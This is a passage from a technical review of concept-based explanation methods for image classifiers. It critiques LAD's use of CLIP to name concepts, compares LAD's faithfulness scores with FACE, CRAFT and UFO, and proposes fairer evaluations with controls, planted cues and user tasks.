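The technique comes from *What does CLIP know about a red circle?* (Shtedritski, Rupprecht and Vedaldi, 2023), which found that drawing a circle on an image makes CLIP respond mainly to the marked part. But this works reliably only in large versions of CLIP. In one test, CLIP had to match the names of body parts to marked points on an animal. On birds, the best version matched 58% of the names correctly, while ViT-B/16, the size LAD uses, matched 22%. Guessing would have given 8%. On a second dataset with six kinds of animal, the two versions scored 58% and 34%. LAD's error rate may be lower, because its maps are coarse and it doesn't have to tell a dog's mouth from its nose. Still, many of the scores that LAD treats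 as fixed are probably wrong.

The circle can also change what CLIP detects. When Shtedritski and colleagues drew circles on photographs of people, ViT-B/16 assigned 56% of them to categories such as "criminal" or "thief", up from 24% without the circles. If the circle changed a phrase's score equally at every point of the grid, the shape of the phrase's map would stay the same, but the phrase could score higher than others just because of the circle.

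### Fitting only the directions

With S fixed, LAD looks for the table W, without negative entries, that minimises

½ ‖A − S Wᵀ‖².

LAD solves for only one of NMF's two factors, which is tractable, so it finds the best possible W for the given scores instead of one of several local minima. The fit takes 0.03 seconds per class, compared with 0.5 for CRAFT and 2.6 for FACE. The first explanation of a class takes longer, because generating the phrases adds about 15 seconds and computing the CLIP maps about 6.

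LAD doesn't use CLIP to explain a new image. The encoder produces the activations, and LAD estimates the concept activations from W alone:

Ŝ = max(0, A W (WᵀW)⁻¹).

This formula finds the amounts of each direction that best rebuild the activations and sets any negative amounts to zero. LAD can then refine the result in small steps. The original head turns the rebuilt activations, Ŝ Wᵀ, into class scores. LAD retrains neither the encoder nor the head, so it leaves the classifier unchanged.

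The three images from the NMF example illustrate the two stages. Suppose CLIP scores stripes correctly but gives grass a score of 1 in every image, including image 2, which has no grass. The best-fitting directions are then (1, 1, 0) for "stripes" and (0, 0.67, 0.67) for "grass".

| Image | Activations | CLIP's scores (stripes, grass) | Estimated from W (stripes, grass) | Contributions to the zebra score |
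|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4, 1) | 3, 1 | 3, 1.5 | 9 + 1 |
| 2 | (2, 2, 0) | 2, 1 | 2, 0 | 6 + 0 |
| 3 | (1, 2, 1) | 1, 1 | 1, 1.5 | 3 + 1 |

The second stage has corrected CLIP's mistake by removing grass from the concepts assigned to image 2. Akash and colleagues make the same argument about real classifiers. Across 50 images, CLIP gave the concepts fairly uniform scores, and the scores were much more spread out after the fit. They conclude that the classifier's activations, not CLIP, determine which concepts remain.

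CLIP still strongly influences how LAD divides the credit. The zebra photograph had two exact explanations, one splitting its score into 9 + 1 and the other into 6 + 4. LAD returns only one of them, depending on CLIP's scores for how much stripe and grass each image contains. If the scores for the three images are (3, 1), (2, 0) and (1, 1), the fit returns d1 and d2. If they are (2, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 1), it returns d1 and d1 + d2. Both fits are exact, so the classifier's activations give no reason to prefer either.

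### Results on photographs

Akash and colleagues evaluated LAD with the insertion and deletion tests from the FACE paper. Bhusal and colleagues define the deletion score for r concepts as

[(acc₀ − acc₁) + (acc₀ − acc₂) + … + (acc₀ − accᵣ)] / (r + 1),

where accₖ is the accuracy after setting the k most important concepts to zero. The insertion score is the average height of the accuracy curve as concepts are added to a blank list of activations. With 25 concepts, the highest possible scores are therefore about 0.96 for deletion and 0.98 for insertion. Several of LAD's insertion scores are exactly 0.980, which suggests that Akash and colleagues used the same formulas.

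These results are for a ResNet-34 on 500 ImageNet classes, with 25 concepts per class. The last column converts the deletion score into a number of deletions, assuming that all predictions were right at the start.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Average number of deletions (out of 25) after which the prediction was still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAD | 0.973 | 0.902 | 1.5 |
| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 | 0.6 |

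LAD is slightly better at insertion and FACE at deletion. Akash and colleagues also report that LAD matched the strongest earlier method on Places365, a dataset of scenes. On four other ImageNet classifiers, LAD had the highest deletion score for two and FACE for the other two.

| Classifier | LAD | FACE | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegNetY-8GF | 0.953 | 0.951 | 0.940 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.914 | 0.952 | 0.867 |
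| ResNeXt-50 | 0.867 | 0.961 | 0.861 |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 0.946 | 0.781 | 0.804 |

The last two rows don't fit Akash and colleagues' description of the gap between LAD and FACE as small in every case. On ResNeXt-50, LAD's predictions were still right after 2.5 deletions on average, while FACE reached the highest possible score. On MobileNetV3-Large, a compact network, FACE's reconstructions kept the right class for only 86% of images and CRAFT's for 84%, compared with 99.9% for LAD's. Akash and colleagues suggest that fixing the concept activations stabilises the fit on such networks.

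They consider LAD's lower deletion score on the ResNet-34 acceptable in exchange for named concepts. FACE can choose any factors that help match the activations and predictions, while LAD is restricted to what its phrases cover. They also say the gap narrows with more concepts, and report that both scores improve steadily as the list grows. However, the highest possible scores also rise with the number of concepts.

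| Concepts per class | Insertion | Highest possible | Deletion | Highest possible | Deletions after which the prediction was still right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.860 | 0.909 | 0.5 |
| 25 | 0.973 | 0.980 | 0.902 | 0.962 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 0.985 | 0.990 | 0.953 | 0.980 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.956 | 0.990 | 3.4 |

Nearly all of the improvement in insertion matches the rise in the limit. The deletion score is higher with 100 concepts than with 10, yet it takes more deletions to change the predictions. LAD's score of 0.953 with 50 concepts therefore doesn't show that it has matched FACE, which scores 0.939 with 25.

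### Medical images and a transformer

Names could be especially useful in medicine, where a doctor could compare them with known signs of a disease. Akash and colleagues trained a classifier to sort photographs of the retina into five classes, four of them diseases. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each class, was 0.755. They replaced CLIP with BiomedCLIP, a version for medical images, and used a finer 14 × 14 grid.

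| Images | Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | LAD | 0.980 | 0.954 |
| | FACE | 0.980 | 0.863 |
| | CRAFT | 0.980 | 0.850 |
| | ICE | 0.980 | 0.455 |
| Skin lesions | LAD | 0.980 | 0.418 |
| | CRAFT | 0.940 | 0.366 |
| | FACE | 0.790 | 0.254 |

On retinal images, LAD's deletion score almost reaches the limit. Akash and colleagues attribute this to the small, clearly bounded areas where signs of retinal disease appear. In one photograph of age-related macular degeneration, the concept named "drusen-like structures" marked the yellow deposits typical of the disease. The researchers also suggest that a doctor could spot a problem when a concept's name doesn't match the area it marks.

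The skin lesions are an example of such a disagreement. Most concepts fell on the lesion's border or the surrounding skin, rather than on the interior, where dermatologists look for irregular pigment and colour. "Irregular shape" formed a ring around the edge of ordinary moles, and "fluid filled" formed one around the edge of vascular lesions, although fluid would presumably be inside. Akash and colleagues report this as a limitation and advise against reading the explanations as complete clinical reasoning.

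They explain the low deletion score by the same pattern. Removing concepts at the border leaves the evidence in the interior intact, so the prediction hardly changes. This can be only part of the explanation if they used the formula from the FACE paper. In that test, the head receives only activations rebuilt from the remaining concepts, so any interior evidence for the prediction must belong to some of those concepts. The insertion score of 0.980 means that the most important concept alone almost always restored the right class, yet the prediction was still right after about 14 of the 25 deletions. Many of the 25 concepts therefore seem to contain much the same information about the class, despite their different names.

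LAD also had a problem with ViT-B/16, a transformer that represents an image as one list of activations for each patch plus a separate summary list. Its head uses only the summary, but LAD rebuilt the patches and left the summary as it was. The insertion score was 0.98 and the deletion score 0.02. Akash and colleagues warn that this deletion score isn't comparable with the others, because the untouched summary still contains information from the original image. The untouched summary also affects the insertion score, which they take as a sign that the reconstruction works. If predictions stay correct after nearly all the concepts are removed, they can also be correct when hardly any have been added.

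The maps, which are easier to interpret, were diffuse. The map for "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head, and the one for "cold blooded" marked the rock and water around a crocodile. Some phrases about colour and texture, such as "yellow peel" on a banana, did better. Akash and colleagues call this a negative result and think transformers need a different version of the method.

### Did the words cause the gain?

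The main evidence that language matters is an experiment in which Akash and colleagues let the algorithm learn the concept activations instead of fixing them to CLIP's scores. This turns LAD back into ordinary NMF.

| Version | Accuracy after reconstruction | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed to CLIP's scores | 1.000 | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| Learned | 1.000 | 0.942 | 0.507 |

Without the fixed scores, predictions were still right after about 12 of the 25 deletions. Akash and colleagues conclude that the phrases determine which directions LAD finds and don't merely label them. Fixing the scores clearly does change the directions, but the experiment changes two things at once, because the concept activations in the first version are fixed and also come from meaningful phrases. They didn't test unrelated phrases or arbitrary fixed maps, so they can't tell which of the two caused the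 improvement.

Other results suggest that meaningful phrases may not be necessary. FACE reached 0.939 on the same network without any, and CRAFT scored between 0.804 and 0.940 on the four other classifiers. The learned version performs much like ICE, which also applies NMF to each position in the image and scored 0.484 on a ResNet-34 in the FACE paper. Changes unrelated to language can also have a large effect, as FACE's sensitivity to its starting point showed.

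An invented example shows how arbitrary maps could do well. Suppose the two phrases for the toy zebra images are "piano keys" and "red door". CLIP gives "piano keys" a score of 1 in all three images, and "red door" a score of 1 in image 2 and 0 in the others. Since W can't have negative entries, the best fit gives "red door" no direction. "Piano keys" gets the direction (2, 2.67, 0.67), the average of the three lists of activations. Inserting "piano keys" alone produces zebra scores of 10, 5.4 and 4.6, compared with real scores of 10, 6 and 4. Deleting it reduces all three to 0, so an explanation that credits everything to piano keys would do very well in both tests.

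This shows why a control with meaningless phrases is needed. It doesn't show that LAD's phrases are interchangeable, because real classes have more varied images and 25 phrases. Similar controls have given surprising results before, as with VLG-CBM's "bird pizza" concepts. In *Waffling around for Performance* (2023), CLIP classified images using either descriptions from a language model or random words and characters. The random text did slightly better on satellite images (44.3% vs. 43.3%) and on food (83.3% vs. 82.8%).

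*Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?* (2024) reports a related test with real descriptions assigned to classes at random. When CLIP classified images without the class names, its accuracy with these random assignments was similar to its accuracy with the language model's own, and higher on two datasets.

These experiments concern CLIP's own predictions, not explanations of another classifier, and they don't rule out that meaning sometimes helps. In *Waffling around for Performance*, the language model's descriptions changed more individual predictions than random text did, and combining the two raised accuracy with one version of CLIP from 58.6% to 60.2%. Factorisation methods can also use a random-word control. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) factorises the activations of models that process both images and text, and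 compares how well each concept's words and random words fit the same pictures.

### What keeps a name attached to its direction?

Even if meaningful phrases do improve the scores, the names could still be wrong. When LAD fits W, it uses CLIP's scores to link each phrase to a direction. After that, labelling an image "grass" means only that its activations contain some of the direction given that name.

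The first toy example shows how easily the link can break. CLIP gave grass a score of 1 in every image, and the second stage corrected the error in image 2. Suppose the word "grass" were replaced with "piano keys", and CLIP again gave all three images a score of 1 because none contains a piano. The table S would be identical, and so would W and the contributions. According to the explanation, piano keys would then have added 1 point to the zebra score of image 1. The same calculation that corrected the error for grass would have given the grass direction a false name, and neither the reconstruction nor the deletion score would reveal this.

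This weakens the argument that the encoder reshapes CLIP's scores. The reshaping shows that LAD doesn't just repeat what CLIP detects. But CLIP's scores are also the only evidence for the names, so a concept that moves away from them loses some of that evidence. The change could be a correction, as with the grass in image 2, or the direction could now represent something other than its name. We would need a separate record of what the images contain to tell which, and Akash and colleagues don't report a test of name accuracy or a user study.

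They do offer some visual evidence. In several pictures of electric guitars, "maple neck" marked the neck each time, while FACE's most important factor marked a different part in each picture. They chose the examples by a rule fixed in advance, taking the image with the median insertion score for its class, rather than picking the best ones. This suggests at least some concepts consistently mark the part they name, but a few examples can't show how often that happens across 500 classes.

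The insertion scores give a reason for doubt. On the ResNet-34, a score of 0.973 implies that the most important concept alone restored the right class for more than 80% of the images. If that concept is "maple neck", its direction alone is usually enough for the head to predict "electric guitar" out of 1,000 classes. Either the classifier needs little more than a neck to recognise a guitar, or the direction also contains much of what the guitar images have in common. In the second case, the name describes only part of what the concept contributes.

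The explanation can also miss a cue that isn't on the phrase list. Suppose many of a classifier's zebra training photographs had one agency's logo in the bottom corner, and the classifier learned to rely on it. A language model that suggests phrases from the word "zebra" alone would be unlikely to include "agency logo". CLIP uses real images to rank the phrases, but it can't add any. The activations caused by the logo would still be in A, so the fit would assign them to whichever phrases had high scores in the same places, perhaps "dry grass". The user would then see a plausible reason for the prediction instead of the misleading cue. FACE or CRAFT might also mix the logo with something else, but a person who looked at the most active crops might still notice it.

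The lists go beyond the parts of an object. They include "player shoes" and "crowd in the background" for "basketball", and "paramedics nearby" for "ambulance". LAD could therefore reveal that a classifier relies on common surroundings. It is least suited to finding cues specific to one dataset, which are often the ones a user most needs to know about.

### How new is the combination?

Whether LAD is the first method to meet all three requirements depends on how strictly one applies each. TCAV and TEXTER fall short because they don't fully account for the score. TextUnlock came closer, but its named explanation describes an added bottleneck. LAD connects more directly to the classifier by sending its rebuilt activations through the original head.

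LAD is also less exposed than most bottleneck models to Sammani and colleagues' objection to CLIP-based explanations, because it re-estimates every concept activation from the classifier's own activations. It still uses CLIP to rank the phrases and to decide which direction gets which name. Keeping the original encoder and head limits how much CLIP can distort the account of what the classifier calculates, but users still have to trust CLIP on whether "maple neck" is the right name for one of the classifier's directions.

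## What does a fair comparison require?

Akash and colleagues judge LAD's faithfulness by insertion and deletion, but no test of that kind can check whether a concept has the right name. In the zebra example, swapping the names "stripes" and "grass" left every contribution unchanged. The swap would also leave the reconstruction error, SURF's two errors and the insertion and deletion curves unchanged, because none of their formulas uses the names. With 25 concepts and 25 names, all of the about 1.6 × 10²⁵ possible assignments get the same faithfulness score.

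Name accuracy has the opposite weakness, because an activation that detects a concept perfectly may have no effect on the classifier's scores. Suppose the classifier's head ignores an activation that detects fences. A bottleneck model on the same encoder might well use that activation to predict "zebra", since many people photograph zebras in zoos. Its "fence" concept would then be accurately named and affect that model's scores, but it would be wrong as an explanation of the original classifier.

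To show that a method's explanations are faithful and that its concepts are accurately named, a paper needs to measure both properties on the same classifier with the same concepts. High faithfulness on one classifier and accurate names on another don't show that the method can achieve both together.

### UFO: two goals in one method

An early attempt to vary two such goals within one method came from Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *UFO*. UFO explains a trained classifier with the help of a *probe dataset*, a set of images in which people have marked the concepts. It usually learns two linear functions, one from the classifier's activations to concept values and one from concept values to the classifier's outputs. Fitting them minimises

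λ₁ × mismatch with the classifier + λ₂ × mismatch with the concept labels.

The strictest version of faithfulness requires the explanation to match all the outputs on every possible image. Ramaswamy and colleagues consider this intractable, so they test two weaker versions, in which the explanation must match either all the outputs on the probe images or only the predicted class. Yes-or-no concept values count as the easiest to understand, followed by probabilities and then unrestricted numbers. Each explanation may use only 16 or 32 concepts.

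The team explained a ResNet-18 that recognises scenes. The table shows the average distance between the explanation's outputs and the classifier's (lower is better), for a version with two classes, indoor and outdoor, and one with 16 groups of scenes.

| Concept values | 2 classes, match all outputs | 2 classes, match prediction only | 16 groups, match all outputs | 16 groups, match prediction only |
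|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes or no | 4.20 | 7.13 | 2.95 | 12.59 |
| probabilities | 6.79 | 5.00 | 2.54 | 7.81 |
| unrestricted numbers | 0.93 | 15.08 | 1.26 | 9.81 |

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations become less faithful as they become more understandable. Only the column for 16 groups and all outputs shows this pattern at every step. With two classes and all outputs, probabilities did worse than yes-or-no values. With two classes and only the prediction to match, unrestricted numbers did worst, although matching the size of the outputs doesn't count toward that goal.

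The yes-or-no version also takes its concept values from people's annotations instead of the classifier's activations. If it is less faithful, that could be because it has no access to what the encoder detected, rather than because yes-or-no values are too coarse. Unrestricted numbers, as the team notes, can contain information about concepts that nobody labelled, so some of their extra faithfulness could be leakage. The experiment suggests that restricting what a concept value may contain often makes an explanation less faithful, but it doesn't show that naming concepts accurately has the same effect.

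The concepts changed even more than the distances. For each scene class, the team took the ten most important concepts under each of the six combinations of goals and compared every pair of lists. The median overlap was two concepts for the two-class model and one for the others. With yes-or-no values, the top three concepts for "bedroom" were "bed", "building" and "pillow" when the explanation had to match all the outputs, but "cap", "buffet" and "saucepan" when it had to match only the prediction.

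The two-class explanations used 16 concepts each, and any two lists of ten from the same 16 would share at least four. An overlap of two therefore means that the explanations usually used different sets of 16. This is partly because the team removed correlated concepts separately for each form of concept value, and the explanations didn't all start from the same candidates. Two methods can thus give quite different reasons for the same prediction because their designers chose different goals or word lists.

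### What people can do with concepts

The same group had already studied how many concepts people can handle. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) recruited 125 people and gave them photographs of scenes with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts. Participants ticked the concepts they could see, and a web page used their ticks to calculate scores for four classes. Participants then guessed which class the model had predicted. Another group of participants saw example images for each class instead of concepts.

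| Explanation | Share of present concepts that people ticked | Median time per image | Model's prediction guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

The team used only photographs for which the correct ticks lead to the model's own prediction. Someone who ticked perfectly and chose the class with the highest score would have been right every time, so mistakes in recognising concepts lowered accuracy by about 35 percentage points. Longer lists took more time and didn't improve the guesses. When asked how many concepts they wanted, 82% of participants chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. These results apply most directly to explanations where people judge the concepts themselves. If the method reports its own concept activations, people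 don't have to tick concepts, but they have to trust the activations.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested understanding more directly, with 1,150 participants. People studied images together with the classifier's predictions, and some also saw heatmaps. They then had to predict the classifier's output on new images without any explanation, so a heatmap couldn't simply give the answer away. The *utility* of an explanation is

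accuracy of people who trained with it / accuracy of people who trained without it,

combined over three rounds of training. The best heatmaps scored 1.34 for huskies and wolves, 1.13 for leaves and 1.00 for two species of fox. On the same kinds of task, CRAFT's unnamed concepts later helped more than these heatmaps with the huskies, where the classifier relied on the background, but not with the foxes.

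Colin and colleagues also included a control, a heatmap calculated without the classifier. It scored 0.95, 1.02 and 0.94, so the gains in the first two tasks don't come just from having something extra to look at. The heatmaps' deletion scores predicted their utility poorly, and the relationship may even have been slightly negative. This may not carry over to concept explanations, but it is a good reason not to use a deletion score in place of a test with people.

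Two recent studies tested whether named concepts help people make decisions. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) asked 705 people either to spot fraudulent emails or to tell two species of sparrow apart. On the emails, people were right 76% of the time on their own, 81% when they saw the model's prediction and 83% when they also saw its six concepts. The difference between 81% and 83% could be due to chance. On emails the model got wrong, however, people who could see but not change the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the prediction.

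Bogani and colleagues conclude from both tasks that concepts help only if the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to identify, and people change the concept values. The last condition is uncertain because participants chose whether to change any values, and those who did may have been more careful anyway.

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) had 12 people trained in dermatology diagnose skin conditions and 104 others play blackjack. With bottleneck models, people agreed with the model more often, but their decisions weren't significantly more accurate. The model was right only 70% of the time on the skin images, so agreeing with it more often was not necessarily an improvement.

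None of these experiments gave one group of people named image concepts and another group the same concepts without names. The closest test is in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), which concerns medical measurements over time. The researchers removed the names and descriptions from their concepts but kept the underlying measurements and weights. A language model compared these explanations with lists of individual measurements for 50 clinical episodes. It rated the unnamed concepts as less actionable than the lists. In another step, a language model summarised the lists in words, and these summaries scored higher than the named concepts on concept quality. Much of the apparent advantage of concepts could therefore come from the wording, at least when a language model is the judge.

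### One classifier, one layer, equal budgets

A fair comparison of these methods should use the same trained classifier, split at the same layer. Otherwise, differences between the explanations could come from differences between the networks. For instance, the published accuracies for bottleneck models on the CUB bird dataset had baselines about 15 percentage points apart. A bottleneck model can be included if it uses the same frozen encoder, and the comparison then treats its class scores as predictions of the original classifier's scores.

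This condition excludes methods that need a special network, such as FaCT. Results from one classifier may not hold for another, since LAD beat FACE at deletion on MobileNetV3 but lost to it on ResNeXt-50. The comparison therefore needs several classifiers, and several random starts for methods whose concepts change between runs.

The methods also need to use the same number of concepts, because even random concepts contain more information as their number grows. Researchers have to say what they are counting, since five concepts for each of 101 classes can mean five separate concepts per class or a shared dictionary of 505. NCC measures the number of concepts that contribute to a single score, which may be smaller still. Equal numbers of concepts can also take readers different amounts of effort, since one MCD concept can contain many directions, and interpreting ten image crops takes longer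 than reading "maple neck". Reporting results for 5, 10, 25 and 50 concepts would at least show whether the ranking depends on the number of concepts.

### Agreement with the original classifier

The explanation's scores should match the original classifier's across all classes. In the SURF benchmark by Kumar and Ahuja, HU-MCD's explanations nearly always gave the right top class, but the rank correlation between its class scores and the classifier's was only 0.149, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Agreement over all classes also counts errors on classes that no user would ask about, so a comparison should report the score for the predicted class and its closest rivals separately.

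The choice of test images also matters. If a classifier is 90% accurate, a rival model that is always right agrees with it on 90% of images but reproduces none of its mistakes. Agreement on the misclassified images should therefore be reported separately.

A fair comparison should also test agreement under distribution shift, on images that differ from the training set. Two heads can give the same scores while stripes and grass occur together, but different scores when they don't. Koh and colleagues' bird images with swapped backgrounds would be a suitable test. But somebody has to choose the shifts, and a method could fail on strange images that the classifier will never encounter in use.

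### Checking the names

Testing name accuracy requires images with reliable concept labels that were not used to find or name the concepts. These images should also resemble the ones the classifier will be used on. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained one scene classifier twice, using concept labels from two photo collections, ADE20k and Pascal. Network Dissection gave 60 of 123 units very different names for the two collections; unit 239 was "pool table" with one and "horse" with the other. TCAV's directions for 32 concepts had an average cosine similarity of 0.078 between the collections, so the two directions for the same word were, on average, almost at right angles, although most detected their concept reasonably well within their own collection.

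The same researchers found that many concepts are harder to detect than the classes they are meant to explain. In one explanation of "bathroom", this was true of all five of the most important concepts, including "toilet" and "shower". They argue that explanations should use only concepts that are easy to learn. This seems a little too strict, because several unreliable cues can add up to a reliable decision. Still, it is reasonable to doubt that a classifier recognises bathrooms by their toilets if it detects toilets poorly.

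Ordinary photographs can also fail to show that a concept is misnamed. A "beak" concept that responds to the whole bird will be right on nearly every picture of a bird. Sinha and Zhang describe a study in which bottleneck models still predicted a concept after researchers masked the part of the image that contained it. A test of name accuracy should include masked images like these, along with oracle heads where the correct rule from concepts to classes is known.

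The main obstacle is the concept labels. CUB's are noisy, most datasets have none, and a fixed list may not contain the concept a discovery method finds. Unnamed concepts can be compared only after someone names them, and all methods that need this step should use the same naming procedure. People's labels aren't a safe reference either. In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025), participants described concepts of varying precision, and their labels contained about as much information for concepts that generalised as for concepts that misrepresented an action or a spatial relation.

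### Controls and a planted cue

Each control replaces one part of an explanation with something meaningless. Using random directions shows how much of a score any set of concepts would get, and using random importances shows whether the measure depends on the importances at all. Using unrelated words shows whether the meaning of the phrases contributes anything. The tests of LAD lack this last control.

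A control can score well because the test is too easy, even if the method is useful. For example, the budget may be so large that random concepts can rebuild the activations. Controls that use unrelated words can also mislead, because CLIP may give "piano keys" nearly the same low score everywhere, while the scores for a relevant phrase vary. If the method does worse with unrelated words, we can't tell whether it needed the phrases' meaning or just the variation in their scores. Using phrases from other classes, or assigning real maps to the wrong images, would help separate the two.

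None of these controls shows what the classifier relies on. To measure that, researchers can build a dataset with known concepts and plant a false cue, such as a small blue square in the corner of every zebra picture. They train one classifier on these pictures and a second on the same pictures without the square. Removing the square from test images shows how much the first classifier depends on it, and a good explanation should assign the square about that much importance. The second classifier is useful because some methods get their phrases from a language model. If a method gives both classifiers the same explanation, it has missed the difference between them and described what people expect of zebras.

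Synthetic data has weaknesses too. Models trained on photographs may fail to recognise simple shapes, as Schmalwasser and colleagues found with Grounding DINO. A blue square is also much easier to isolate than most real cues. Even if a method finds the cue, its explanation may not help people identify it. Colin and colleagues describe an earlier study of a classifier with known biases, in which the concept-based explanations tested didn't help people identify the attributes responsible.

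### A task for users

The user task should depend on what the classifier does, not on whether the explanation sounds right. In the questionnaire for *Concepts from Representations*, volunteers see an image, a prediction such as "lorikeet" and phrases such as "brightly colored plumage with green, blue, and red feathers". They rate whether the phrases describe the image faithfully and have a clear causal relationship to the prediction. But they can't tell what caused the prediction. The phrases would look just as convincing if the classifier had recognised the bird by the branch it was sitting on.

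A better task is the one from Colin and colleagues, in which people predict the classifier's output on new images. The classifier's output should be wrong for half of these images, so participants can't succeed just by recognising the animal. One group would train without explanations, one with unnamed concepts, one with the same concepts and their names, and one with the names shuffled. The difference between the groups given unnamed and correctly named concepts would measure what the names add. If shuffled names helped as much as the real ones, the benefit wouldn't come from their meaning.

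Studies with human participants are expensive, and results from online volunteers may not apply to doctors or engineers. *ConSim* (2025) uses language models in place of people to predict a model's output from concept explanations. This makes it practical to compare many methods, but a language model may already associate stripes with zebras and predict correctly even if the explanation is poor.

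### A scorecard with invented numbers

The numbers in the following scorecard are invented for illustration. It compares three imaginary methods: a factorisation without names, a bottleneck model with a new head, and a combined method that names its concepts and keeps the original head. On every row, 100 is the best possible score. For name accuracy, 0 means no better than guessing, and a label like "factor 7" also scores 0.

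| Invented results | Unnamed factorisation | Bottleneck model | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the original, ordinary images | 90 | 75 | 85 |
| Agreement with the original, shifted images | 85 | 55 | 75 |
| Planted cues found in the original | 80 | 25 | 45 |
| Name accuracy | 0 | 90 | 70 |
| Agreement with the model that would be in use | 90 | 100 | 85 |
| *Average of the five rows* | *69* | *69* | *72* |

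Someone auditing a deployed classifier needs to know what it does, including its mistakes. The first three rows matter most to them, and on all three the factorisation ranks first, the combined method second and the bottleneck model last. The auditor would still have to look at the factorisation's image crops, describe the findings in words and test those descriptions for accuracy too.

Someone building a new model may have no old classifier to explain. Name accuracy and agreement with the model being used then matter most, which reverses the ranking of the methods. The bottleneck model's contributions add up exactly to its own scores and its names are the most accurate, while the factorisation has no names. The builder would also want to know the new model's prediction accuracy. If it gets 78% of images right and the original gets 80%, the better explanation comes with a two-point loss in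 accuracy. The planted-cue test would have to be repeated on the new model, because the bottleneck model's score of 25 means only that it rarely revealed the cues in the old classifier.

The combined method has the highest average, although it isn't the best choice for either purpose. A method can get a high average by being acceptable on every row, and the result also depends on how many rows happen to measure each property. Without the row for ordinary images, for example, the combined method would average 69 and the bottleneck model 68.

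Controls could also change how we read the scorecard. Suppose the combined method's agreement on ordinary images were 85 with its real phrases and 84 with unrelated words. The meaning of the phrases would then add almost nothing to its faithfulness, and the evidence for its names would be the name accuracy of 70. If that score fell only to 60 when the names were shuffled among concepts of the same class, most of it would come from things that tend to appear in the same pictures, such as the neck, strings and body of a guitar.
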